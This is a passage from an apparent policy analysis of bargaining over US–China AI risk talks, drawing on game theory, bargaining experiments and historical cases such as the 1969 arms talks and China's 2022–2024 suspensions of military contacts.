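An eager government can't undo the damage by saying it doesn't care much, because it would say that whether or not it were true. It may not be able to hide its interest either. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, notes that the openness of the American political system makes it hard for people in it to hide what they want, while foreign governments may or may not face similar scrutiny. This would put Washington at a disadvantage when it is the eager side, and would help Beijing conceal its interest when the roles are reversed. Staying quiet also has a drawback at home, because the speeches that lead the other side to demand more for talks may be the same ones that persuade a legislature to fund safety research.

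### When both sides hide their interest

If both governments hide how much they want to talk, they may not talk at all. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. In the US–China case, the eager side is the buyer of the talks and the less eager side is the seller, whose valuation is the least it would accept for taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, either party may decline to take part, and no outsider subsidises them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal. Each party has a reason to misstate its valuation to get better terms, and some worthwhile deals fail as a result.

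In their main example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say from 0 to 100. Under the best procedure, they make a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. One such procedure has both sides name a price at the same time and settle on the average if the buyer's is higher. An eager government that values the talks at 70 would offer about 55, and one that would lose 50 by taking part would ask for about 58. They would not talk, although a price of 60 would have left both better off.

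On these assumptions, about 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the less valuable deals, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the possible gain. Concealment therefore does more harm to modest talks, such as an exchange of testing methods, than to talks that both governments badly need.

The theorem also requires doubt about whether the talks are worth holding. If the lowest plausible value of talks to one government exceeded the highest plausible loss to the other, a concession worth an amount between the two would always be acceptable to both. Myerson and Satterthwaite add that their result can fail when there are only a few possible values, as in the example with 8 and 3, where any fixed concession worth between 0 and 3 would produce talks every time. The hidden value can prevent talks in that example only because the less eager side chooses how large a concession to demand.

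The eager side should therefore hide how much it values the talks if the other government already knows they are worthwhile and is only deciding what to demand in return. If the other government doubts that there is anything to gain, the eager side may do better to show some enthusiasm.

Fixing the price in advance avoids part of this dilemma, because exaggeration no longer changes the terms. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) calculates that a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the median buyer's value exceeds the median seller's cost. But governments that want to keep AI talks apart from other disputes have in effect chosen a price of zero, which may not be a well-chosen one.

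### Keeping the issues apart

Schelling illustrates the case for keeping issues separate with a negotiation over tariffs on cheese and cars. One country could improve its terms by threatening a punitive change in some other tariff. But if the other country's negotiators have no instructions to discuss anything except cheese and cars, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion. This protection depends on negotiators being unable to discuss other issues, so it is weak between Bessent and He Lifeng, who each lead both the AI and tariff talks.

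Separation also rules out deals like the one in which Washington gained 7 and Beijing 3, which is one reason to expect pressure to abandon it. Harstad's *Linking Issues* models two countries and two issues, and finds that linking always offers some gain and that the countries will always link the issues if they first bargain over the agenda. A government that wants separation must therefore also refuse to bargain over the agenda.

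Even a strict agenda can't stop a tariff dispute from affecting the AI talks. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) models governments that can punish a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. Linking punishments this way can strengthen cooperation on both issues, but a breach on one may then end cooperation on the other. Lohmann also identifies conditions under which governments do better to separate domestic and international issues.

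Separating the issues is least likely to work when the other government sincerely believes they are connected. Its refusal to talk is then genuine, and waiting for it to back down may achieve nothing. The eager side could agree to discuss the connection, for instance how computing power relates to dangerous capabilities, without offering to change any rule. But this concedes that the connection exists, and the other government will base its next demand on that concession.

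If the link is tactical and the less eager side wants to drop it, a smaller gesture may be enough. When an opponent is ready to retreat, Schelling advises helping him show that the retreat is consistent with his earlier position. For example, a session in which Beijing puts its objections to chip controls on record would let it tell its public that it had raised them.

Strict reciprocity is a less rigid policy, under which the two sides exchange only like for like, such as one testing method for another or one incident report for another. This keeps chips out of the talks while recognizing that each side gives something up by taking part. But the less eager side decides how deep the talks go, because neither government goes further than the other will match. Reciprocity also works badly when the two have unequal things to disclose, since the leader's test results may be much more valuable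 than the follower's, and it doesn't help with a task that only one of them can do. The two sides can also argue for a long time about what counts as equal. Schelling notes that a clever opponent can show that the phrase "proportionate contributions" has several meanings.

### Changing what a refusal is worth

An eager government can also look for a better outside option, such as an arrangement with friendly countries. Contrary to the usual advice, this can leave it worse off when the other side does not know how much it values talks. Suppose the eager government can get 2 elsewhere if the talks fail, whether it is very worried or only slightly worried. The largest concession it will make for talks falls from 8 to 6 if it is very worried, and from 3 to 1 if it is slightly worried. The less eager side now demands the larger concession if it thinks the chance that the government is very worried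 is above 1/6. At the original estimate of 30%, it demands 6 where it would have demanded 3, and a very worried government ends up with 2 instead of 5. At 50%, the same outside option helps, because the demand falls from 8 to 6.

An alternative avoids this problem if it is worth more to a more worried government. If it is worth 4 to the very worried government and 1.5 to the slightly worried one, the dividing line stays at 3/8 and the other side's high and low demands both halve. Better domestic defences against stolen models or escaped agents might work this way, though they take money and time. A treaty with allies is a poor substitute for an alert line to Beijing or Washington.

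The eager government can change the other side's incentives by making refusal less attractive, for example by publishing its offer so that other countries see who declined it. If declining lowers the less eager side's payoff by 2, the dividing line in the example moves from 3/8 to 1/2, and the rise in its estimate to 50% no longer gives it a reason to ask for 8. This fails when the public in the refusing country admires the refusal. Harsher pressure tends to undermine the separation of issues. If Washington threatened to tighten chip rules until talks began, it would be linking the issues itself and could hardly object when Beijing did the same.

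The eager side may avoid making concessions altogether by starting with talks that require so little of the other side that it clearly gains from them. Exchanging the names of duty officers, or a list of technical terms, reveals almost nothing. Neither government can seriously doubt that such a step is worthwhile, so the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified does not arise. The eager side gives up depth and loses time, which matters if it thinks the danger is close. The less eager side can still ask for concessions at the second step, when the eager government has told its public that the talks are a success and would find a walkout embarrassing. This approach fails from the start if the main drawback is the meeting itself, for instance because a government thinks that attending would give its rival standing or set a precedent.

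### Putting concessions out of reach

The eager side can also commit itself to a limit on what it will concede. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, even if the buyer has shown how much he likes the house.

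A legislature can strengthen a government's bargaining position by limiting what its negotiators can accept. Schelling argues that American negotiators who are free to make the best deal they can may end up conceding, because their partners expect them to prefer a concession to failure. Their position is firm if Congress has fixed it by law and will not meet in time to change it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) builds on this with the win-set, the set of all agreements that a negotiator could get accepted at home. The larger it appears, the more other governments can press the negotiator for concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

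In the example with 8 and 3, a law that capped the concession at 3 would solve the problem. The less eager side would ask for 3 however alarmed the eager side sounded in its speeches, and the talks would always happen. A cap of 1 would be even better for the eager side, but it would prevent the talks if they left the other government worse off by 2. The ideal cap is just above that loss, which outsiders can't observe. A legislature that bans chip concessions outright isn't trying to set the cap there.

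Putnam stresses that smaller win-sets make negotiations more likely to break down. Before Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falklands, one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. A small win-set also makes promises less reliable, because people at home may block what the negotiator has agreed to. When Western leaders negotiated an economic package at Bonn in 1978, the Americans had to convince the others that President Carter was too constrained to promise more on energy, yet strong enough to deliver what he did promise.

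The constraint must also be hard to undo. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. For chip controls, the equivalent is to lobby the people who keep the controls in place. Putnam found that the Bonn deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each key government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. American negotiators invited their counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Chipmakers that want to sell to China could have a similar influence.

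A government can use public opinion to rule out concessions only if the public can see both its opening position and the result. Schelling points out that an opponent with no such public may therefore insist on secrecy. Talks about AI incidents would need a good deal of secrecy anyway, so public opinion would constrain a government less there than in a tariff dispute.

Musgrave concludes that an executive's independence may matter less for forcing linkage than for resisting it. In his account, President Nixon made Japan limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, and people inside and outside his administration urged him to use it, but he refused to link security and trade in those cases. A president constrained by Congress can tell Beijing that he cannot trade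 away chip controls, but he may also find it harder to stop Congress from attaching its own demands to the AI talks.

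## Experiments on bargaining and on public reactions to talks with rivals

In Rubinstein's model, the side less harmed by delay gets most of the gain, and the other side agrees to this at once. Economists have tested this prediction in laboratories since the 1980s. The results are sometimes close to it and sometimes far from it, depending largely on how delay hurts the bargainers.

### Unequal costs of delay

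In *Effects of fixed costs in two-person sequential bargaining*, Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal (1990) had two people take turns proposing how to divide 30 Israeli shekels, with no fixed last round. Each round of delay cost one of them 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5 (0.2 and 3 in a second experiment). In theory, if the person with the low cost proposes first, she should get all 30 shekels. If the other person proposes first, he should keep only 0.1, the amount another round would cost her. Zwick and Mak survey these experiments in *Gaming with Fairness* and report that low-cost players did make extreme demands and, with experience, generally got what the theory predicts. Later experiments with similar designs produced the same result, whether the players were dividing a gain or a loss.

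In the same year, Weg and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which delay shrank the money instead. Two players divided 60 shekels, and each round of delay cut the value of one player's share by 10% and the other's by 50%. Under the theory, the first proposer should get 91% of the money if they are the patient player, who loses less from delay, and 18% if they are the impatient one. But in the average final offers, first proposers got less when they were the patient player.

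A rule that both players should go home with equal sums fitted the results much better, and it would explain the reversal. After one rejection, each shekel is worth 0.9 shekels to the patient player and 0.5 to the impatient one, so their sums are equal only if the patient player takes about 36% of the original amount.

Zwick and Mak attribute the contrast to what the weaker player can achieve by refusing. When the money shrinks, he can keep refusing until both have almost nothing, which removes the inequality. When each round costs a fixed sum, refusing widens the gap, so he has little reason to protest.

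This suggests that the eager side's bargaining power during a delay in AI risk talks depends on whether the delay also reduces what the less eager side stands to gain. If the danger is an escaped AI agent that could damage both countries, a long stalemate hurts both, and the eager side has some power to hold out for equal terms. If the eager side's problem is that its leader has promised an agreement by a certain date, the delay doesn't hurt the other government. This second case is closer to the game with fixed costs, in which fairness gave the weaker player little protection.

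Zwick and Chen's *What Price Fairness?* tested how much money people will give up to resist unfair offers. Pairs divided 50 Hong Kong dollars, and each rejection cost the stronger player between $0.50 and $5 and the weaker player between $10 and $14.50. Some weaker players rejected an offer and then proposed a split that would leave them with less than they had just turned down. Zwick and Mak read this as an attempt to resist and punish exploitation. Weaker players did it more often when rejection cost the stronger player more, and less often when it cost them more themselves. They also did it less as they gained experience, while the stronger players' opening demands did not fall over the same period.

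Economists disagreed for years about how to explain such behaviour. Werner Güth and colleagues concluded that strategic theory stops predicting behaviour when its implications are socially unacceptable. Ken Binmore and colleagues replied that people begin with an equal split because it is an obvious compromise, and drop it when they understand the game. In a 2007 experiment, Binmore's group first had subjects play against robots programmed to settle on a convention, such as equal shares. When the subjects played one another, they started with the convention they had learned and gradually moved to an equilibrium of the game.

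Zwick and Mak conclude that neither side of the debate has won. They say the stronger party usually presses its advantage, the weaker one appeals to fairness, and the two settle somewhere between the theoretical prediction and an equal split. Diplomats have more practice at bargaining than laboratory subjects, so fairness will restrain them less if Binmore is right that its influence fades with experience.

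### Exits that ought not to matter

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the rule that an outside option matters only to a bargainer who would do better by leaving. They compared it with an older approach, which treats the option's value as the disagreement point, so that even a poor alternative improves a bargainer's share. The rule predicted behaviour better than the older approach did.

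*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied discount factors, outside options, the chance that the game would end suddenly and the order of play together. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the bargainers often wasted part of the gain. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference, though the theory predicted the direction of effects better than their size.

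An experiment that Weg and Zwick published in 1994 is harder to reconcile with the theory. Pairs divided $20, and each round of delay cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. Half of the design added a right to quit, which left both players with none of the $20 and the delay costs they had already run up. A player who cares only about money would almost never quit, so adding this right should have made no difference.

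The right to quit had a large effect. By the third game, when the low-cost player proposed first, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of the games without a right to quit and in none of the games with one. When the high-cost player proposed first, the figures were 28% and 11%. High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the mere possibility of quitting seems to have been enough to make low-cost players hold back.

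Rapoport and colleagues observed extreme divisions in a game that the weaker player couldn't leave. Governments can call off talks whenever they like, so those divisions probably overstate what a less eager government can extract. The weaker player would also have good reason never to start such a game, and a government can likewise decline to start talks. The eager side should keep a visible ability to walk away, even when walking away would hurt it. This advice fits the theory badly but follows from how people behaved in the experiments.

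Schelling's tactic of committing in advance also works less well in the laboratory than in theory. A recent experiment used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Some responders could first bind themselves to reject low offers. This gave them the same incentives as a normal proposer, yet they asked for less than proposers usually do. When both sides could commit at the same time, some proposers did so even though they could gain nothing by it. Governments may likewise announce red lines that don't help them.

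### Agreements at the last minute

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) studied the tendency of laboratory bargainers to agree just before time runs out. This tendency was far more robust than other features of the outcome, such as who got how much. It also occurs outside the laboratory; in one sample of court cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

A deal reached on the eve of a summit is weak evidence that one side was desperate, since bargainers in equal positions also wait until the end. It would be better evidence if only one side's terms had changed sharply in the final days.

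*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment that varied how tight the deadline was. Opening proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at every level of pressure. But under more pressure, bargainers were less likely to agree on an equal split and more likely to reach no agreement, especially when their opening proposals had clashed. This suggests that a tight deadline mainly raises the risk of failure. The result is weak evidence about a summit that matters much more to one leader than to the other, because both sides in the experiment faced the same deadline.

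### Warm words and firm words

The subjects in these experiments knew, or could work out, who was in the weaker position. Whether *appearing* eager hurts a negotiator is a separate question. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2019) comes nearest to testing it. In a distributive negotiation, such as haggling over a price, each side's gain is the other's loss.

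Jeong and colleagues first asked 355 people to write to a seller offering $115 for a used phone listed at $155. They told half to be "warm and friendly" and half to be "tough and firm". The warm messages were longer and more polite, with more greetings and thanks, while the firm ones contained more bare commands. Most of those told to be warm said they would have written in about the same style without instructions.

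The researchers then used these features to write real offers, either firm or warm, to 775 people selling iPhones on Craigslist in 15 American cities. Every message offered 80% of the asking price. About 31% of the sellers in each group were willing to lower their price. Of these, sellers who received a firm message conceded an average of 75% of the requested discount, compared with 66% for those who received a warm one. Jeong and colleagues put the extra saving at $35 a phone, but their other figures imply about $8. The average phone cost $435, so the requested discount was about $87, and the difference between the groups was 9% of that.

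The effect was larger in the laboratory. Jeong and colleagues recruited 98 pairs and dropped 28, mostly because of software faults. The remaining 70 bargained by online chat over an antique sugar bowl, for a bonus of up to $2 each, and every buyer opened with an offer of $250. Warm buyers paid $397 on average and firm buyers $347. The gap was already present in the sellers' first counteroffers, which averaged $471 to warm buyers and $414 to firm ones. Sellers in both groups reported enjoying the negotiation equally.

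They suggest that politeness signals dependence on the other side, which is close to Emerson's view of power. Separate raters did judge the firm buyers more dominant. But a buyer's manner doesn't necessarily reflect how much they want the item. In the message-writing task, every writer, warm or firm, was asked to imagine having looked for the phone for a long time and being very excited to buy it. The experiments therefore show that friendly wording can raise a price, but they give only indirect support to the claim that revealing eagerness does.

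Other experiments suggest the opposite. In one, negotiators who displayed positive emotion were better at gaining concessions when one side's gain was the other's loss, and people made more extreme demands of those who displayed negative emotion. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of cooperative negotiators tend to do better when there are joint gains to find, because they share more information.

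AI risk talks involve both exchanging information and haggling over terms. Two governments comparing ways to test a dangerous model need each other's information, and they could get less of it if they treat each other coldly. Demanding looser chip controls in return for attending is closer to haggling over a price.

One of the four researchers, Francesca Gino, was later accused of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. The other three have said on Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators report where their data came from, that she did not help collect the data for any of the four studies in this paper. In November 2023, one of them announced a full independent audit of the paper.

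### Reactions at home

A leader who seeks talks with a rival also has to persuade people at home. President Nixon, long known as an anti-communist, opened relations with Communist China in 1972, and Americans have said since then that only Nixon could go to China. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea with survey experiments, which randomly vary what respondents read. They found that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy.

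A hawk can therefore approach Beijing or Washington with less fear of a domestic backlash. By Putnam's reasoning, though, this freedom could be a disadvantage in negotiations, because a hawk who cites opposition at home as a reason not to concede is harder to believe.

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dovish president has to make concessions to win the same support as a hawkish one, and that these go to hawks at home rather than to the rival. Their evidence is a formal model and a comparison of arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, so it lacks an experiment's random assignment.

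In the model, most senators cannot tell whether a treaty is safe. They know that a dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other country cheated, so they put little trust in his assurances. A hawkish senator with expertise can reassure them, and the president can win that senator's endorsement by spending more on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. If the senator is hawkish enough, the endorsement persuades the others even when they know about the deal, because such a senator would not support a dangerous treaty in exchange for that spending.

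Nixon gave up little to get the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. His administration promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration had been "determined to do [this] anyway". The Senate approved both agreements by 88 votes to 2.

Jimmy Carter, whom many senators saw as a dove, faced much greater demands over the next treaty. Senator Sam Nunn asked him to raise defence spending by at least 4 to 5% a year in real terms, instead of the 3% he had requested. Carter announced an increase of about 4% in December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate in 1980. Barack Obama won approval for New START, a treaty with Russia, after agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons.

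Concessions to domestic critics could make the effects of eagerness for talks hard to recognise in chip policy. A president whom Congress considers soft on China might win support for AI talks by tightening export controls. An observer looking for a concession to Beijing would see the opposite and conclude that eagerness had cost the United States nothing, although American chipmakers had lost sales. A similar motive could explain the November 2026 chip rule, but its timing alone is not enough to show that.

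The tactic may also work less well with China than it did with Moscow. Kreps and colleagues note that the Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered, whereas China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. A president can also hold talks without asking the Senate, and would need Congress mainly for steps that require new law, which might include making companies report serious AI incidents.

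Survey experiments may exaggerate how closely voters follow talks with rivals, because every respondent reads about the leader's decision. Shortly before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Senators and officials are likely to matter more than voters in talks on a technical subject such as an incident channel.

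### From paid volunteers to governments

The equal split that restrained many subjects' demands depends on a shared unit. Half of 30 shekels is 15, but nobody can say what volume of chip sales is worth half as much as an alert line. Zwick and Mak point out that disputes outside the laboratory usually involve several principles of fairness, each implying a different deal. Beijing could argue that fairness means equal access to computing power. Washington could answer that both countries benefit from fewer accidents, so neither owes the other anything. Appeals to fairness may then do less to restrain demands than to give each side a respectable reason for refusing.

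People also seem to object to some advantages more than others. Zwick and Mak compare a basketball team that has taller players with one that plays downhill on a sloping court. They conjecture that bargainers more readily accept pressure from someone who is patient or has a good alternative than from someone who benefits from the rules, for instance by having the last word. If officials react the same way, an eager government will resent a counterpart who controls the agenda and adds a condition on the last day more than one who is in no hurry. The conjecture rests largely on comparisons between games that also differ in other ways.

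A laboratory subject who rejects a poor offer gives up her own earnings, whereas in a government one agency may reject the offer while another bears the loss. Zwick and Chen's subjects resisted more when it cost them less, so divided responsibility should make the eager government more stubborn than its overall interests warrant. It could equally lead the less eager government to refuse talks that would benefit it.

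Experience may also affect governments differently from experimental subjects. The subjects in Binmore's 2007 experiment played repeatedly but with different partners, so they could learn how the game worked without building a reputation. Washington and Beijing face the same opponent every time, so the eager side has a reputation to protect and may resist for longer than Zwick and Chen's subjects did. The low-cost players in the shekel experiments also needed practice before they got everything the theory predicted they would, and the two governments have had only a few AI meetings to learn from.

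## Earlier negotiations in which one side wanted talks more

In real negotiations, unlike experiments, historians have to work out which side was in the weaker position from what officials wrote and did. Three negotiations can be compared: the American delay of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union in 1969, Beijing's suspensions of military and nuclear contacts with Washington between 2022 and 2024, and the US–China agreement of 2015 on commercial cyber theft. For each, the questions are which side wanted the talks more and what the evidence is, what the other side asked for in return, whether it carried out a threat to withhold the talks, whether the eager side conceded anything, and what became of the talks.

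### Arms talks in 1969

In the summer of 1968, Moscow accepted Washington's proposal for talks on limiting nuclear missiles, to begin that September. Washington postponed them after Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August. By the time Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet Union was the side asking when they would start. *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a volume of once-secret American papers published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, documents the Soviet approaches. On 2 January, Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a diplomat, asked Henry Kissinger about the talks. Kissinger replied that the incoming administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing itself. In February, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Nixon that his government was ready to begin immediately, though it was not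 pressing for an early reply.

Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt guessed that Moscow wanted to influence American decisions on new weapons. He advised the administration to be aloof and to avoid "great zeal" in approaching the Soviets or answering their overtures. Kissinger likewise advised Nixon before the February meeting to be "polite, but aloof", according to the Office of the Historian's *11. Editorial Note*.

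In a letter to his secretaries of state and defence on 4 February, Nixon said that the timing of arms talks should depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Vietnam peace talks in Paris. He said this might mean waiting longer than the government's own technical review required, and that in public the administration should leave open the possibility of no talks at all. He knew that the Soviets were pressing for talks and that many Americans wanted them too. The letter appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*.

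That letter is the best evidence that some of the delay was deliberate, but Nixon had other reasons to wait. Sonnenfeldt had expected the review and consultations with European allies to take time in any case, and the Office of the Historian devotes the first chapter of its volume on the arms talks to nine months of preparation. Nixon also told President Charles de Gaulle of France that an agreement on arms alone would create "a sort of euphoria of peace" while the Middle East, Berlin or Vietnam could still start a war. If he believed this, he was linking the issues because he thought they were parts of one problem, as Haas would put it, and not simply to get concessions from Moscow in return for talks it wanted.

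According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon insisted on linking other issues to better relations with Moscow. Yet over twelve days in February 1969, he told Dobrynin, congressional leaders and de Gaulle in turn that he was not setting a condition for talks. These denials made the policy easier to defend at home, but they also gave Moscow reason to think the talks would probably happen anyway.

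In April Kissinger, using talking points that Nixon had initialled, proposed that an American envoy meet a North Vietnamese negotiator, in Moscow if the Soviets wished. The two would have about two months to agree on the outline of a settlement. Nixon was willing to begin arms talks, leave the status quo in Europe alone, consider a summit and discuss relaxing trade restrictions. Dobrynin asked directly whether this meant that without a settlement in Vietnam there would be no arms talks and no further discussion of the Middle East. Kissinger replied that Washington would go on talking but would take measures that might complicate the situation. He had dropped the threat to withhold talks and made a vaguer one about the war.

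Dobrynin promised to pass the proposal to Hanoi within 24 hours. He added that Moscow might recommend certain steps but would never threaten to cut off supplies, because China was already accusing Moscow of betraying a fellow socialist country. By June he could report only that his government had forwarded the message with a recommendation, and that Hanoi thought it knew its own requirements better. Kissinger pointed out that the Soviet Union supplied 85% of North Vietnam's military equipment. Whether or not the Soviet leaders could have changed Hanoi's position, they would not break publicly with an ally during their quarrel with China, even for arms talks they may have valued highly.

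The Soviets also tried to look less eager. At a private dinner on 5 May, Dobrynin told Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that Soviet leaders were disturbed by speculation in the American press that economic pressure had made them anxious for talks. More than a month earlier, they had instructed Dobrynin not to raise the subject with anyone on his own initiative. He added that the delay, together with American charges that the Soviets were building for a first strike, had caused great suspicion in Moscow. Thompson's account is in the Office of the Historian's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East*. The models of hidden valuations would predict such an instruction, although telling an American diplomat about it undermined its purpose.

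Thompson told Dobrynin that Secretary of State William Rogers hoped to discuss a date and place within days. Thompson was acting on instructions, but Kissinger pointed out to Nixon that the conversation took place before the president had decided how to proceed, according to the Office of the Historian. The State Department was therefore offering the talks while the White House was seeking concessions in exchange for them. Soon afterwards the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the linkage in writing, arguing that making one problem wait for another would create a vicious circle. Nixon noted on Kissinger's covering memorandum that the letter had "no conciliation in it except style".

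By 11 June Washington had offered to begin the arms talks anyway, although Vietnam was no nearer a settlement. Six days later the Soviets presented a new plan for the Middle East, and Harold Saunders, who followed the region for Kissinger, saw some movement in their position. They now accepted that both sides would be bound by a final signed document before Israel began to withdraw, but they still wanted Israel back behind its pre-war lines and still ruled out direct negotiations. Saunders thought that hard bargaining had brought the Soviets a long way in six months. The delay in arms talks can explain little of this movement, because the Soviets had begun to shift in December 1968, before Nixon took office, and they presented the June plan after Washington had made its offer.

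Moscow then took its time. The Office of the Historian's papers show that in late September Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, questioned whether the American "military-industrial complex" wanted arms control. He also repeated his doubts about Washington's intentions, given its plans for missile defences and multiple warheads. Rogers assured him that the administration wanted to start without further delay, and Gromyko promised to pass this on to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Dobrynin did not bring Nixon a date until 20 October, when he suggested 17 November. Nixon objected to the proposed location, Helsinki, but not to the date. He then complained that the Soviet Union had done nothing about Vietnam since the United States stopped bombing the North a year earlier, apart from some help with the shape of the negotiating table.

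Washington withheld the talks for about five months and got Moscow to forward a message and make a recommendation to Hanoi. Moscow then took about four months to answer, and the available papers do not show whether this was retaliation, caution or slow decision-making. Washington's loss was modest because it needed much of the time to prepare. The talks produced two agreements, both signed on 26 May 1972, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

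Nixon signed the SALT agreements at a summit in Moscow in 1972. Kissinger had told Dobrynin in June 1969 that there was no prospect of a summit without a settlement in Vietnam, but the war was still going on, so that condition had also lapsed. Defenders of linkage can reply that it eventually worked. Nixon had mined Haiphong harbour, North Vietnam's main port, less than three weeks before the signing, and the Soviet leaders still received him. Their interest in the agreements may well have restrained them. But by then they had a treaty to lose, and they also had to consider grain purchases and the new American relationship with China, so the summit is poor evidence of what a government can gain by refusing to open talks.

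### Military and nuclear contacts, 2022 to 2024

Washington made most of the requests for contact between the American and Chinese armed forces. By mid-2023 the Pentagon was complaining that Beijing had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior meetings since 2021. Such complaints are partly public relations, because a government looks responsible when it asks for a crisis line and is refused. But Washington kept asking in private too, and Beijing often refused, which is reasonable evidence that Washington wanted talks more.

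Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Two days later, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military contacts: talks between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on five other matters, including climate change and illegal drugs. It named no condition for resuming any of this. The measures were a punishment that did relatively little harm to China's economy. Beijing could not have been bargaining over the visit, which had already ended, but it may have hoped to discourage another. The break was not complete, since the two countries' defence ministers met in Cambodia that November.

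In 2023, China refused a meeting that the United States wanted, apparently to get sanctions on its defence minister, Li Shangfu, lifted. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian fighter aircraft and missiles, and he became defence minister in March 2023. When the Pentagon proposed that Li meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, at a security conference in Singapore that June, Beijing refused. Chinese officials said that the United States should correct its mistakes and create the right conditions, which was widely understood to refer to the sanctions. American officials answered that the sanctions did not prevent Li from meeting Austin on official business.

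For a day or so in May, it looked as if Washington might ease the sanctions on Li to make a meeting possible. President Biden said the matter was under negotiation, but the State Department then said it had no plan to lift them. Austin and Li shook hands at a dinner in Singapore but had no substantive conversation. Xi Jinping dismissed Li in October, for reasons with no obvious connection to Washington, and this ended the demand that the sanctions be lifted. Nobody can know which government would have given way if Li had stayed in office.

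On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to restore military contacts, fifteen months after Beijing broke them off. The United States made no visible concession on Taiwan or sanctions in return. Beijing wanted a successful summit, and because it had already removed the minister in dispute, it could resume contacts without appearing to back down.

Washington made a concession over drugs. In 2020, citing abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities, it had placed a forensic science institute of China's Ministry of Public Security on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Overdoses of synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, and Chinese officials had complained that the listing obstructed cooperation on fentanyl. The Commerce Department removed the institute the day after the summit, and the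 State Department defended the decision by pointing to the steps China was willing to take against traffickers. A joint working group met in January 2024, and Beijing imposed controls on three fentanyl ingredients that September.

This is the closest precedent for the claim that an eager Washington will loosen export controls to restart talks, but it is a small one. The listing concerned a single institute, and removing it did not noticeably change the balance of technology between the two countries. Washington got action against traffickers in return, as well as meetings, and the administration could show voters a benefit. None of this would be true of a general loosening of controls on advanced chips.

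The nuclear talks did not last as long. Officials from the two countries met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first arms control consultations in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it was holding off on discussing another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The ministry said that the United States would have to respect China's core interests and create the necessary conditions for further talks. In October, the United States approved another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $2 billion and including air-defence missiles.

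Beijing probably wasn't giving up anything it valued. Before the halt, American officials had complained that the Chinese had offered no substantive reply to the ideas for reducing nuclear risks that Washington had presented the previous November. If Beijing saw little or no value in the consultations, suspending them was a way to protest without losing much, not an attempt to use them as leverage. Chinese military writers have their own reasons for doubting the value of such talks. The halt also didn't end all cooperation on nuclear risks. That September Beijing gave Washington some notice of an intercontinental missile test, and in November, the Los Angeles Times reports, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

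The restored military contacts have been usable but easy to interrupt. The two sides held defence policy talks in January 2024 and talks on safety at sea in April, and Austin met Li's successor, Dong Jun, in Singapore at the end of May. In November Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos, which American officials attributed to the latest arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing had resumed the contacts in November 2023 without receiving a concession in return, and a year later it could still withhold them.

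### The cyber agreement of 2015

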